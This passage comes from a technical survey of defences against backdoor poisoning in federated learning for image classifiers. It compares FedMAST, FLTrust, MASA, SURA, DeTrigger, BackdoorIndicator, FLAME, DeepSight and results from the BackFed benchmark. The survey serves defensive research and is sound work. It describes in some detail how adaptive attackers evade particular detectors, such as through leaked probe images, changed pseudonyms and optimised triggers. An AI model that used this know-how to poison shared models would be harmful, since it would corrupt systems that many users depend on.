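3. If fewer than five clients remain, it readmits the least suspicious ones, but never those with a spectral flag or extreme scores.
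4. It checks the accepted group as a whole. If this group is much further from the historical norm than the rejected group, the server assumes that it has kept the wrong clients and chooses again.
5. It averages the accepted updates if the round looks reliable. If not, it takes their coordinate-wise median and leaves the round out of its history. With fewer than three updates, it keeps the old model.

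The percentile rule produces some false positives even when no one is attacking. About 15% of experienced clients are always above the 85th percentile, so the server flags them whenever that percentile exceeds 0.5.

Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, FedMAST had an average ASR of 1.51% over 200 rounds and a main-task accuracy of 94.84%. It accepted no malicious updates in four of the attacks and at most 7.7% in the other two. It also rejected 4–24% of honest updates, with a few clients affected most. Five clients had 69% of their updates rejected, compared with 13.5% for honest clients overall. Comparing updates with those from past rounds evidently still leaves some honest clients repeatedly flagged. Unusual labels may not be the cause, because in one test the five most rejected clients had label mixtures much like everyone else's.

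The final step, containment, also contributes to the low ASR. The server used the median instead of the average in 56–100% of the rounds with an attacker, and Subramanian and colleagues did not test FedMAST without this step. Their main runs started with a record of 50 attack-free rounds. Without that record, the server accepted a malicious update in each of the first two rounds, and the ASR reached about 20%. The server then rejected the next 98 malicious updates. Protection weakened as attackers approached half of the clients in a round. With five attackers among ten clients, the ASR averaged 8.15% and ended at 14.3%.

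Subramanian and colleagues built the adaptive attack against FedMAST themselves. The attacker knows how FedMAST works but can't see its thresholds, its records or the current honest updates. Over the full run, FedMAST had an attack success rate of 1.53% and main-task accuracy of 92.26% against this attack.

The adaptive attack did not hide well. At least 99.8% of its updates exceeded each of the three voting thresholds, much like those of the ordinary attack it was based on. The attack that aligns updates layer by layer was harder to detect, even though it was not designed against FedMAST. Fewer than 2% of its updates exceeded any one of the three thresholds, and FedMAST detected it almost entirely through spectral drift. Subramanian and colleagues leave attacks on the spectral record to future work, so the good result on their adaptive attack provides little evidence about the robustness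 of spectral drift, the part of FedMAST that matters most against the stealthiest attack they tried.

### Checking how the client trained

A server can also ask whether an update is the product of real training. In *SecureFedGuard* (2026), each client sends two short summaries, or sketches: one of its final update and one of the gradients it accumulated on the way. Both use the same random linear projection $\phi$, with 512 numbers by default. For plain SGD with a constant learning rate, the update is $-\eta$ times the sum of the gradients, so the sketches must satisfy

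$$\phi(\Delta_i)=-\eta\sum_k\phi(g_{i,k}).$$

The server measures the mismatch relative to the length of the update's sketch and gives the client a weight of $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $d$ is the mismatch and $\sigma$ is 0.35. If an attacker trains normally and reports the true gradients but multiplies its update by ten, the mismatch is 0.9 and the weight drops to about 0.04. If the attacker reverses the update's sign instead, the mismatch is 2 and the weight is practically zero.

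This check is useful against updates that someone has altered after training, including in transit, but it can't detect data poisoning. If a client trains faithfully on poisoned data, its update is still the sum of its gradients, so the mismatch is zero and the weight is 1. The equation doesn't test whether the labels were true. The client also reports the gradient sketch itself, and *SecureFedGuard* acknowledges that an attacker could fabricate it.

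SecureFedGuard therefore adds a second test. The server finds the ten main directions in which the round's updates vary and measures how much of each update lies outside them, $r_i$. It keeps a running average for each client, $M_i\leftarrow0.9M_i+0.1r_i$, and reduces the weight of clients whose average stays high. This test can catch a client that follows the training procedure but uses poisoned data, provided that the backdoor shifts the client's updates outside the main directions and the client poisons often enough. Very intermittent poisoning makes the test less effective, but usually weakens the backdoor too.

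Monitoring the training losses that clients report has the same limitation as the gradient sketch. Suppose a fifth of a client's examples carry a trigger, and the shared model gives the attacker's answer to them with 1% probability. Each of these examples has a loss of about 4.6, so together they add about 0.92 to the client's average loss. The server might notice this at first, although an honest client with difficult data could report a similar figure. As the model learns the backdoor, the extra loss disappears, so the malicious client's losses fall like those of an honest client. The client can also report false losses.

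### How much history a server has

All these methods require clients to take part in more than one round. If a server draws $n$ of $N$ clients at random in each of $T$ rounds, each client appears $Tn/N$ times on average. With 10 of 100 clients drawn per round, each client appears an average of 30 times over 300 rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction task had 83,293 participants, with 100 in each round, which gives an average of 0.36 appearances over 300 rounds. About 70% of those participants would never take part, and only about 5% would take part more than once.

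Even 30 appearances may be of limited use, because the basic version of FLANDERS can forecast a client's update only if the client also took part in the previous round. When 10 of 100 clients are drawn at random each round, only about one in ten of those drawn meets this condition. The server scores the others by their distance from the current shared model, a method Gabrielli and colleagues compare to Multi-Krum. They consider FLANDERS better suited to a few dozen or a few hundred organisations than to millions of devices. FedMAST's spectral test needs five appearances from a client, which take 50 rounds on average at that rate. In the word-prediction task, only about three of the 83,293 participants would reach five appearances in 300 rounds. FedMAST turns the spectral test off when fewer than five clients have that much history, so the test would probably never run in that task.

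New clients are also a problem because they have no past updates to check. STAR-FL's formula gives them a perfect score, while FedMAST can compare them only with other clients, past and present. The server could give new clients little weight until they have a record, but in a large population almost every client is new, so the model would learn very slowly.

A record is also useful only if the server can keep linking it to the same client. FedMAST requires a stable pseudonym for each client, and Subramanian and colleagues did not test attackers that change theirs. STDLens's permanent expulsions achieve little if an attacker can rejoin under another name. Members of a consortium have known identities, but in the phone systems that *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes, the server does not use device identifiers. Adding them would let the server monitor each phone's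 history, but would somewhat weaken the privacy that federated learning is supposed to protect.

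## Testing a client's model with gradients the server computes

A server can judge a client without any record of the client's past by running the client's model. The server adds the client's update $\Delta_i$ to the weights $w_t$ it sent out, then feeds the trained model $w_t+\Delta_i$ data of the server's choosing. This measures how the network responds, whereas the detectors described so far measure properties of the update itself, such as its length or direction.

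The response can reveal more because a network's behaviour depends on the combined effect of many small weight changes. Two updates of similar length and direction can produce models that react differently to the same picture. In *BackdoorIndicator*, Li and Dai report that FLAME, which does not test the models, caught every malicious update on CIFAR-10 when the attacker trained at about the same rate as the honest clients. When the attacker trained at a lower rate, FLAME caught none, and the backdoor worked on 83% of triggered pictures. Their own detector, which tests each model, caught 96–99% of malicious updates at every rate they tried in that setting.

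Backdoors are hard to detect because the server doesn't know the trigger, and a backdoored model handles clean pictures normally. In *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, the server measures how similar each client model's outputs are for each pair of clean samples, then looks for clients with an unusual pattern of similarities. The method had an average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 97.6% on image and text tasks. It doesn't use gradients, which would also show how the model's error would change if its weights, or the pixels of a picture, changed slightly.

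### Comparison with a trusted gradient

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, use a server gradient without running the client's model at all. The server trains the shared model on a small clean dataset, just as a client would, and obtains its own update $\Delta_0$. It then gives each client a trust score

$$T_i=\max\big(0,\ \cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_0)\big),$$

rescales every update to the length of $\Delta_0$, and averages the updates using the scores as weights. An update more than 90 degrees away from the server's gets no weight. Since the server doesn't compare clients with each other, attackers can't win by outnumbering the honest clients. On handwritten digits, the ASR stayed close to zero with up to 95% of clients malicious.

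With 100 clean examples and a fifth of the clients malicious, the ASR was at most 3% on six datasets. However, the only backdoor attack in these tests multiplied its updates by the number of clients. Rescaling, like clipping, removes that advantage but does little against a small backdoor. In the two-weight example, if the server and nine honest clients all compute the update (1, 0), the malicious update (1, 0.3) receives a trust score of 0.958. The backdoor part of the combined update is 0.028, compared with 0.030 for a plain average.

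Kim and colleagues later tested FLTrust with 500 clean images in a harder setting, CIFAR-100 with very uneven data. The mean ASR over six attacks was 92.83%, and main-task accuracy was 27.12%, about half that of FedAvg. A likely reason is that when data are uneven, honest clients' updates have little direction in common, so similarity to the server's update is a poor way to tell honest clients from malicious ones. Cao and colleagues' theoretical guarantee assumes that every client's data and the server's data come from the same distribution. It also contains an error term that grows with $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $|D_0|$ the number of clean examples, so the guarantee is weak for a large network with only 100 clean examples.

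### Making the model unlearn

MASA, the detector in *Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning*, trains each client's model in reverse. The server moves the weights along the gradient of the loss on clean proxy data, not against it,

$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\,\nabla L(w;D_p),$$

so the model gradually loses its ability to do the main task. Backdoored models lose it faster. The paper's explanation is that the weights serving the backdoor are less active on clean pictures, so unlearning falls mainly on the weights that serve the main task. This is an intuition, not a proof, but the loss curves of six clients, two of them malicious, separated clearly on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

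Uneven data make the difference harder to detect, because each model can unlearn only what it learned from its own client's data. MASA therefore first blends each update with the round's average, so that every model reflects some of the other clients' data. It then adds up each model's losses during unlearning and rejects clients whose total is more than one standard deviation above the median.

On unevenly split CIFAR-10, with 500 proxy images and four attackers among 20 clients, MASA rejected about 93% of malicious updates and 1.5% of honest ones, averaged over three attacks. Without blending, the share of malicious updates that got through rose from 6.8% to 12.5%. Setting the cutoff at 1.5 standard deviations had a much larger effect, letting 72% through.

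MASA also needs enough data. On the same uneven split, the ASR was 0.77% with 500 images, 6.78% with 125, 60.37% with 100 and 99.99% with 50. On evenly split data, the ASR was only 1.19% with 50 images.

### SURA

Kim and colleagues designed SURA to work with far fewer images. It keeps MASA's main idea but changes how long the server probes each model and how it measures the result:

1. The server blends the client's update with the round's average $\bar\Delta$ in a ratio of nine to one, which gives the weights $w_t+0.9\,\Delta_i+0.1\,\bar\Delta$.
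2. It measures this model's loss on ten clean, labelled images.
3. It takes 12 gradient steps that raise the loss on the same ten images.
4. It restores the shared model's normalisation statistics and measures the loss again.
5. It rejects the client if the rise in loss is more than 2.03 scaled MADs above the round's median, the same measure of distance that FedMAST uses.

The server then averages the accepted clients' original updates, without the blending.

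The fourth step concerns batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network by their mean and variance. During training, the network uses the mean and variance of the current batch and also keeps running averages for use at test time. Twelve steps on ten images change these running averages as well as the weights, by different amounts for different clients. Let $\ell^{x,y}$ be the loss with weights $x$ and statistics $y$, where 0 means before probing and $K$ means after it. The full rise in loss is

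$$\ell^{K,K}-\ell^{0,0}=\big(\ell^{K,0}-\ell^{0,0}\big)+\big(\ell^{0,K}-\ell^{0,0}\big)+\text{interaction}.$$

SURA measures the first term, the effect of the weights alone. Suppose the weight changes raise a malicious client's loss by 2.0 and an honest client's by 1.0, while the other two terms together add 0.5 for the malicious client and 2.0 for the honest one. Without restoration, the honest client's total of 3.0 looks more suspicious than the malicious client's 2.5.

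When Kim and colleagues held the false positive rate equal, restoration lowered the mean ASR from 29.00% to 0.83% and raised recall from 84% to 94%. Adding up the losses along the way, as MASA does, gave an ASR of 81.70%. With restoration, the ASR was 66.18% with four steps and 0.49% with 16.

The main test ran for 100 rounds with very uneven CIFAR-100 data and 20 clients, four of them malicious. AlignIns collapsed on some runs. The table gives the mean ASR over six attacks and the server's work per round.

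| Detector | Clean images | Loss-raising steps | Mean ASR | Round time relative to FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASA | 10 | 100 | 80.14% | 1.05 |
| MASA, more steps | 10 | 240 | 61.75% | not given |
| MASA | 120 | 200 | 25.57% | not given |
| MASA | 500 | 800 | 0.35% | 1.48 |
| SURA | 10 | 240 | 0.53% | 1.16 |

Removing exactly the malicious clients would have left an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.29%. AlignIns, which uses no clean data, averaged an ASR of 11.50%. SURA's recall was 95.2% and its false positive rate was 1.65%, so about 94% of its flags were correct. The choice of images hardly mattered, even though ten images can show at most ten of the 100 classes. Four different sets gave ASRs between 0.44% and 0.97%.

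SURA did much worse on CIFAR-10 with the same settings but a different network, ResNet18. Its mean ASR was 26.13%, compared with 79.55% for MASA with ten images and 48.65% with 500. The figure in MASA's own paper was far lower, at 0.77%, for the same dataset, network and number of images, although it covered only a single attack. Both detectors evidently depend on details of the training setup.

Kim and colleagues also tested attackers that knew how SURA works. While the ten images stayed secret, the ASR was at most 0.37%. The ASR reached 94.91% when the attacker knew the images and could adjust both the direction and the size of its updates. SURA uses the same ten images throughout training, so a leak would undermine the defense in every later round. Changing the images regularly might limit the damage, since the choice of images seems to matter little, but they did not test this.

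### Gradients with respect to the input

A gradient can also show which pixels to change instead of which weights. *DeTrigger* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2024) uses such gradients to reconstruct the trigger. In a backdoored model, changing certain pixels should push almost any picture towards the attacker's label. In a clean model, the most effective changes depend more on the picture.

For each client and each label, the server computes the pixel gradients on clean pictures and keeps the parts that push the prediction towards the label. Averaging over several pictures weakens the parts specific to any one picture. The server pastes the strongest pixels into the pictures and repeats the calculation to sharpen the pattern. It also divides the network's class scores by a "temperature" of 5 before the softmax. This makes the predictions less confident and, in Lee and colleagues' experiments,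 made the recovered trigger clearer.

The server then checks whether the pattern is compact, using its total variation:

$$TV(x)=\sum_{i,j}\big(|x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j}|+|x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j}|\big).$$

Four white pixels in a square on a black background have a total variation of 8, while four scattered ones have 16. The server treats a client with a low value as a suspect. Some honest clients also have low values and some attackers have high ones, so the server pastes the recovered pattern into clean pictures and checks whether the suspect's model changes its predictions to the target label. If it does, the server tries the same pattern on the remaining models.

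DeTrigger sets to zero the weights in a malicious model that respond most strongly to the trigger, then averages in the rest of the model instead of discarding it. An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows why this can help. Of the ten clients, only the five attackers had pictures of the digits 7 to 9. Excluding the attackers cut the backdoor's success rate from 50.25% to 2.02%, but accuracy on those three digits fell from 90.07% to 37.53%.

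Across four image datasets, DeTrigger reduced backdoor accuracy by up to 98.9%. With one clean picture it blocked about 60% of the attack, and with ten it worked noticeably better. The recovered trigger was hard to recognise for larger pictures and a deeper network, but removing the associated weights still weakened the backdoor. All the attacks used small patches, the kind of trigger the total-variation test is designed to find. A backdoor triggered by purple cars has no fixed patch to recover, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could choose a trigger with high total variation.

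### A planted indicator task

Li and Dai found that a backdoor fades more slowly if someone trains a second backdoor with the same target label into the model. In BackdoorIndicator, the server uses this effect by planting its own harmless backdoor before each round.

For a model that classifies CIFAR-10 pictures, the server takes 800 pictures of other things and gives each a random CIFAR-10 label. It trains the shared model on them, with a penalty for moving far from the original weights, and sends the result to the clients. Honest training should erase what the model learned from these pictures, but training on a backdoor should preserve it for those labeled with the attacker's target, because both tasks attach unfamiliar pictures to that label. When the clients return their models, the server measures each model's accuracy on the 800 pictures separately for each label and rejects any model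 that scores above 95% on any label. That label is also the attacker's likely target.

The normalisation statistics matter here too. The server uses one set for the planted task and another for the main task. When the planted pictures were handwritten characters, main-task accuracy was 72.7% with the wrong statistics and 87.0% with the right ones.

In the CIFAR-10 tests, the server drew ten of 100 clients each round, with one attacker among them. Against a simple pixel trigger introduced late in training, recall was 99.2% and the false positive rate 15.0%, and the backdoor's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 15.5%. Results varied widely by attack, with a false positive rate of 41% in one case. With more evenly distributed data and a faster-training attacker, the backdoor still worked 56.2% of the time even though the detector caught 89.6% of malicious updates.

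An attacker who knew the method reduced recall to 53.0% and achieved a backdoor accuracy of 39.1%. Clipping long updates raised recall to 75.3% and cut backdoor accuracy to 9.9%.

### Whether the server should hold clean data

FLTrust, MASA, SURA and DeTrigger require access to clean data that resemble the clients' data. Li and Dai call such access "rather impractical in FL", and the MASA paper concedes that it may conflict with federated learning's privacy goals. The paper suggests having the clients do the unlearning themselves, but the server would then need a way to verify that malicious clients had done it.

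Cao and colleagues reply that a company can collect a small dataset without using anyone's private data. Google, for example, asked employees to type on its Gboard keyboard. This answers the privacy objection, since the server never sees a client's examples, but suitable data may not exist. Hospitals studying a rare disease, for instance, may have no patients whose scans they can share.

The data also have to be reasonably representative. When 40% of FLTrust's 100 CIFAR-10 images came from one class, the error rate without an attack stayed at 18%. When 80% came from one class, the error rate rose to 90%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

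SURA needs ten labelled images, which weakens the objection because almost any organisation could label that many. But ten images are enough only once the server has a rejection threshold, and Kim and colleagues set theirs using earlier attack-free training runs, which require data from a whole set of simulated clients. They kept that threshold and their other settings for CIFAR-10, and the weak result there suggests that calibrating on a similar task may be important.

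The server can also use generated images. MASA worked about as well with 500 images from a generative model as with real ones, although the generator could already produce CIFAR-10 pictures. BackdoorIndicator depends least on having data like the clients', because its pictures are supposed to be different from that data. Even random noise gave a recall of 90.0%, but the false positive rate was 41.3%, compared with 22.4% for pictures from CIFAR-100.

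### Computing cost

Testing every model takes more work than comparing updates. SURA's 12 steps per client lengthened a round by about 16% in the experiment with 20 clients. With 1,000 phones, the server would have to load 1,000 models and run 12,000 steps per round. The phones train in parallel, so testing could take a much larger share of the round unless the server also tests many models at once.

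DeTrigger examines every label for every client, so ten clients and 100 classes mean 1,000 candidate triggers. For 50 clients and a small network, it took about 0.71 seconds per round on one graphics card, over four times as long as taking a coordinate-wise median. Neural Cleanse, an older method that searches for triggers by optimisation, took about three minutes, 251 times as long as DeTrigger. FLTrust needs just one extra training run per round, however many clients take part.

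## Detectors compared under the same conditions

The best-known scores for most detectors come from the papers that introduced them, each of which used its own choice of attacks, data and number of attackers. Dao and colleagues built the BackFed benchmark to run 14 attacks and 17 defences in one code base, so that differences in scores depend more on the methods than on the experimental setup.

### Why scores from different papers do not match

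The attack schedule varies most between papers. Dao and colleagues found that in some papers the attacker takes part in a single round with an enlarged update, in others it appears once every few rounds, and in others all the attackers take part throughout an attack period. The table gives their attack success rates (ASR) on CIFAR-10 for one fixed trigger, which show how much the schedule matters. In the left column, attackers poison whenever the server happens to select them, while in the right column they take part in only one round and enlarge their updates.

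| Combining rule | ASR, repeated attack | ASR, one enlarged attack |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 100% |
| RLR | 11.3% | 0.0% |

The trimmed mean stops backdoors almost completely under the enlarged attack but does worse than plain averaging under the repeated attack, so testing only one of these attacks would be misleading. Krum does better against the repeated attack than the enlarged one. Dao and colleagues explain that the enlarged malicious updates lay far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum chose a malicious one.

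Many papers also leave out the details needed to adjust for such differences. Lian and colleagues examined 15 peer-reviewed papers that test against DBA, an attack that splits a trigger among several clients. Four do not give the number of attackers, and eight do not say whether the attackers join every round or only when the server selects them. The papers on FLAME and DeepSight, two of the most widely used detectors, omit both facts. In the papers that report the number of attackers, it ranges from one per round to six of ten clients.

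*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) reports a misleadingly named "true positive rate". The term usually means recall, but the paper defines it as the share of flagged models that are malicious, which is precision. In one of its tests, with 40 attackers among 100 clients, this figure was 95.2%, and every model the filter accepted was honest. The filter must therefore have caught all 40 attackers and wrongly flagged two honest clients, so its recall was 100% and its false positive rate 3.3%.

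Coding errors are another problem. According to Dao and colleagues, most attack code adds the trigger after normalising the picture, although a real attacker can only alter the picture itself. The published code for A3FL, an attack with an optimised trigger, allowed pixel values that no real picture can have, and the attack became much weaker after Dao and colleagues corrected this. The code for 3DFed miscalculated a distance inside DeepSight, which made DeepSight look less effective than it was. The Neurotoxin experiments used the same data to train and test the backdoor. In newer work, Lian and colleagues had to repeat all their CIFAR-10 defence runs because their first version mishandled the network's normalisation statistics.

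### How FLAME, DeepSight and RFLBAT work

FLAME combines a filter with clipping and noise. The server computes the cosine distance between every pair of client models and passes the distances to HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points and treats the remaining points as outliers. FLAME accepts only a group that contains more than half of the clients. In a round of ten, the group needs at least six members, so the filter can reject up to four clients even if all ten are honest. The server then shortens long updates to the median length $S_t$ of the round, averages them, and adds random noise to every weight, with standard deviation

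$$\sigma=\frac{S_t}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}.$$

The constants $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ come from differential privacy, a theory of how much noise is needed to hide the effect of any one data point. Smaller values mean more noise. Nguyen and colleagues prove for linear models that larger or more deviant backdoors need more noise, but they rely on experiments for neural networks.

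Their printed formula for cosine distance uses the clients' whole models, not their updates. They argue that an attacker can't change these distances by enlarging its update. That is true for the angle between two updates, but enlarging an update can change the angle between two whole models, because each model is the shared starting weights plus that client's update.

FLAME's filter is meant to remove only the strongest backdoors, leaving the rest to clipping and noise. In one test, 80 of 200 clients were malicious and each poisoned a different share of its data, so there was no clear gap between malicious and honest models. None of the filter's flags was correct, and the backdoor always worked when the filter was the only defense, but it never worked when clipping and noise were added. In its original evaluation, FLAME also cut backdoor accuracy under DBA on CIFAR-10 from 93.8% to 3.2%.

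DeepSight, which Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *DeepSight*, introduced, tries to distinguish poisoned data from data that are merely unusual. Its main test looks at how the change in a client's last layer is spread over the classes. For each class $c$, the server adds up the absolute changes in the bias and in the weights leading to that class, then normalises the squares:

$$E_c=|\Delta b_c|+\sum_l|\Delta W_{c,l}|,\qquad C_c=\frac{E_c^2}{\sum_k E_k^2}.$$

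The detector counts the classes whose $C_c$ is above a fraction of the largest $C_c$, where the fraction is the larger of $1/P$ and 0.01 for $P$ classes. It treats a client as suspicious if the client's count is at most half the round's median, because a low count suggests that a few labels dominate the client's data.

Suppose there are ten classes, so the fraction is 0.1, and honest clients change all ten about equally. Each honest client then has a count of ten, and the limit is five. If an attacker changes its target class three times as much as each other class, the squared change for each other class is 1/9 (0.11) of the target's. This is above 0.1, so all ten classes count and the attacker passes. If it changes the target class four times as much, the ratio falls to 1/16 (0.06), so only the target counts and the attacker looks suspicious. An honest client with one dominant class would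 also have a count of one.

To protect such clients, DeepSight also groups clients that seem to have similar data and rejects a whole group if enough of its members look suspicious. It clusters the clients in three ways: by the direction of their bias changes, by their $C_c$ values, and by how their models' predictions differ from the shared model's on 20,000 random inputs. The server needs no clean data for this, because training on many examples of one label raises the model's score for that label on almost any input. DeepSight then clips the remaining updates. Rieger and colleagues argue that heavily poisoning a dataset exposes the attacker, while lightly poisoning it produces a backdoor too weak to survive clipping and averaging.

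*RFLBAT* (2022) describes a simpler filter. The server uses principal component analysis to compress each update to two numbers, discards outliers, and clusters the remaining updates. Like FoolsGold, it assumes that attackers resemble each other more than honest clients do, so it keeps the cluster whose members are least alike. The paper also assumes that attackers take part in every round and poison half of each batch.

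### Detection scores in BackFed

The main CIFAR-10 test has 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and the server draws ten at random in each round. Training starts with 2,000 attack-free rounds, which bring the model to 74% accuracy. Another 300 attack-free rounds follow with the defence switched on. In the next 300 rounds, every attacker the server draws poisons 20 of the 64 images in each batch. The data are split unevenly among the clients, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, and each attacker has its own data.

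The "rare images" attack uses unusual pictures as triggers, and the A3FL and IBA attacks optimise their triggers against the shared model. This table gives the precision and recall (in that order, in per cent) that Dao and colleagues measured.

| Detector | Fixed patch | DBA | Rare images | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 4.1 / 11.5 | 11.7 / 35.6 | 2.6 / 7.0 | 3.9 / 10.3 | 4.1 / 11.1 |
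| DeepSight | 6.7 / 10.4 | 11.4 / 16.6 | 5.4 / 7.7 | 1.3 / 2.7 | 1.2 / 1.2 |
| RFLBAT | 26.3 / 36.2 | 25.3 / 37.9 | 24.1 / 37.1 | 24.4 / 36.3 | 21.8 / 35.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0 / 83.0 | 83.7 / 83.7 | 83.5 / 83.5 | 84.5 / 84.5 | 81.8 / 81.8 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 10.7 / 66.6 | 13.7 / 100 | 13.6 / 99.2 | 12.9 / 93.5 | 13.5 / 99.3 |
| FLDetector | 40.0 / 20.0 | 40.0 / 20.0 | 40.0 / 20.0 | 40.0 / 20.0 | 40.0 / 20.0 |

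The ASR in the same runs, averaged over the last 30 attack rounds, was as follows.

| Detector | Fixed patch | DBA | Rare images | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 58.2% | 37.8% | 46.6% | 96.9% | 100% |
| FLAME | 84.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% | 99.6% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 68.2% | 24.3% | 49.7% | 96.9% | 100% |
| RFLBAT | 39.0% | 16.7% | 46.9% | 93.8% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2% | 3.4% | 35.4% | 60.5% | 100% |
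| BackdoorIndicator | 81.6% | 2.1% | 24.4% | 17.2% | 100% |
| FLDetector | 51.9% | 30.4% | 41.9% | 93.5% | 100% |

Dao and colleagues measure precision and recall only in rounds with at least one attacker. On average, about 15% of the clients in those rounds are malicious, so flagging clients at random would give a precision of about 15%. FLAME and DeepSight had lower precision than this for every attack, which means they flagged a larger share of the honest clients than of the malicious ones.

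This explains how FLAME can be worse than no defence. Against the fixed patch, its ASR was 84.2%, compared with 58.2% for plain averaging. Judging from its precision and recall, FLAME rejected about four of the ten clients in each of these rounds, the most its clustering rule allows, and nearly all of them were honest. This raised the malicious share of the remaining updates to about 1.5 times its level before filtering, and clipping and noise did not make up for the increase.

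BackdoorIndicator plants a harmless task and checks whether it survives a client's training. Its recall is over 93% in four of the five columns, but its precision is close to random, so it must be rejecting nearly every client. This makes a low ASR easier to achieve because the model hardly changes. In Li and Dai's own tests, its false positive rate was 15% against a simple pixel trigger. The difference may be that the honest clients in BackFed trained too little to erase the planted task.

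FLDetector, which compares each client's update with a forecast, has the same precision and recall for all five attacks. These figures would fit a detector that flagged the same five clients, including two of the ten attackers, whatever the trigger was. Its precision of 40% is well above the random level and second only to Multi-Krum's, although Dao and colleagues criticise it for filtering out too many honest clients.

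Multi-Krum, which discards the updates furthest from their neighbours, is clearly the best detector in this test, but it had unrealistic help because the server discarded exactly as many updates as there were malicious ones, as in the FLANDERS tests. This also rules out false alarms in rounds without attackers. The result still shows that most malicious updates were unusually far from the rest, perhaps because they were longer. The attack with rare images had an ASR of 35.4% under Multi-Krum, so Dao and colleagues are wrong to say that Multi-Krum held the first three attacks below 20%.

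RFLBAT does somewhat better than chance. It looks for attackers that resemble each other, which can't work well in these experiments because about three quarters of the rounds contain at most one attacker.

The ranking changes on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits and letters. Each of its 3,550 clients holds one person's writing, and the server draws 30 clients per round. The table gives precision and recall over 100 rounds, and the false positive rate in rounds without attackers.

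| Detector | Fixed patch | A3FL | IBA | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 13.5 / 69.4 | 11.9 / 63.0 | 0.3 / 1.3 | 39.3% |
| DeepSight | 58.1 / 93.7 | 56.5 / 93.7 | 7.8 / 31.4 | 25.6% |
| RFLBAT | 18.1 / 23.5 | 15.9 / 17.9 | 0.6 / 0.9 | 7.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 26.3 / 26.3 | 13.9 / 13.9 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.0% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 29.5 / 42.7 | 26.9 / 32.1 | 27.3 / 36.5 | 99.1% |
| FLDetector | 10.6 / 21.4 | 10.5 / 21.3 | 10.5 / 21.1 | 5% |

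DeepSight, one of the worst detectors in the CIFAR-10 test, is the best here, while Multi-Krum misses about three quarters of the malicious updates even with a fixed patch, although it is still given the number of attackers. The distribution of labels probably explains DeepSight's improvement. Most people write a wide range of characters, so an attacker that relabels a third of its examples as one character stands out. In the CIFAR-10 test, many honest clients hold mostly one or two classes, so their labels are as unbalanced as the attackers'.

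BackFed leaves out detectors that need clean data, and its table does not cover AlignIns, FedMAST or SURA. Dao and colleagues also warn that their versions of the defences may contain errors and that FLAME is sensitive to its clustering settings.

### Triggers that work before any poisoning

None of the detectors lowered the ASR of IBA on CIFAR-10. In Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table, Multi-Krum caught 81.8% of IBA's malicious updates, almost the same share as for the fixed patch, but the ASR was still 100%. That detection rate contradicts their statement that optimised triggers push every method's precision and recall down to "near-random or ineffective levels". The statement fits FEMNIST better, where Multi-Krum caught only 0.2% of IBA's malicious updates.

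The likely reason is that much of the weakness already exists in a model trained only by honest clients. A model doesn't respond to a fixed patch until someone trains it to, but attackers optimise a trigger by searching for a pattern that already pushes the shared model towards their chosen answer. In A3FL the pattern is a small patch, and in IBA a separate network generates a slight change to the whole image. Dao and colleagues observed an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any malicious client had poisoned the model. A filter that removed every malicious update would leave this weakness in place.

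BackdoorIndicator's result supports this explanation. With a recall of 99.3%, it would have accepted only about two of the roughly 300 updates the attackers sent over 300 rounds, but the ASR was still 100%. The detector also rejected most honest updates, so the model changed little, and attackers who keep tuning a trigger to a nearly fixed model may not need to poison it. A3FL seems to depend more on poisoning, since its ASR under the same detector was only 17.2%.

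A high ASR for an optimised trigger therefore does not prove that a detector has failed. It would be fairer to compare it with the ASR of the same kind of trigger on a model trained only by honest clients. This does not make the model's users any safer, but protecting them would require making the model itself more resistant to such patterns.

Dao and colleagues report that RLR and Krum were the only defences that worked even partly against optimised triggers. RLR, which reverses updates to weights on which clients disagree, held IBA's ASR to an average of 60.8% at the end of the CIFAR-10 attack, although it had reached 100% in at least one round. On FEMNIST, RLR cut A3FL's ASR to 0.2%. But its main-task accuracy there was 27.9% even without an attack, compared with 74.8% for FedAvg, so the model was of little use for its main task. Krum reduced A3FL's ASR to 31.9% on CIFAR-10 but had no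 effect on IBA.

### False alarms when attackers are rare

BackFed's attackers make up 10% of the clients, which is a high share for a system with many phones. Consider a detector that is better than any in the tables, with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. If a share $q$ of the clients are malicious, its precision is

$$\frac{0.95\,q}{0.95\,q+0.05\,(1-q)}.$$

At 10% malicious clients this comes to 68%. At 1%, the share in the earlier example of 1,000 phones, it falls to 16%.

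Leaving out rounds without attackers makes precision look better, because every flag in those rounds is a false alarm. About a third of the rounds in BackFed's CIFAR-10 test have no attacker. With ten clients per round, BackFed's method, which excludes those rounds, would give this detector a precision of about 77% instead of 68%. The separate false positive rate provides some of the missing information. On FEMNIST, DeepSight caught 93.7% of malicious updates that carried the fixed patch but flagged 25.6% of honest ones in rounds without attackers. If both rates held in a population with 1% attackers, only about one flag in 28 would be correct.

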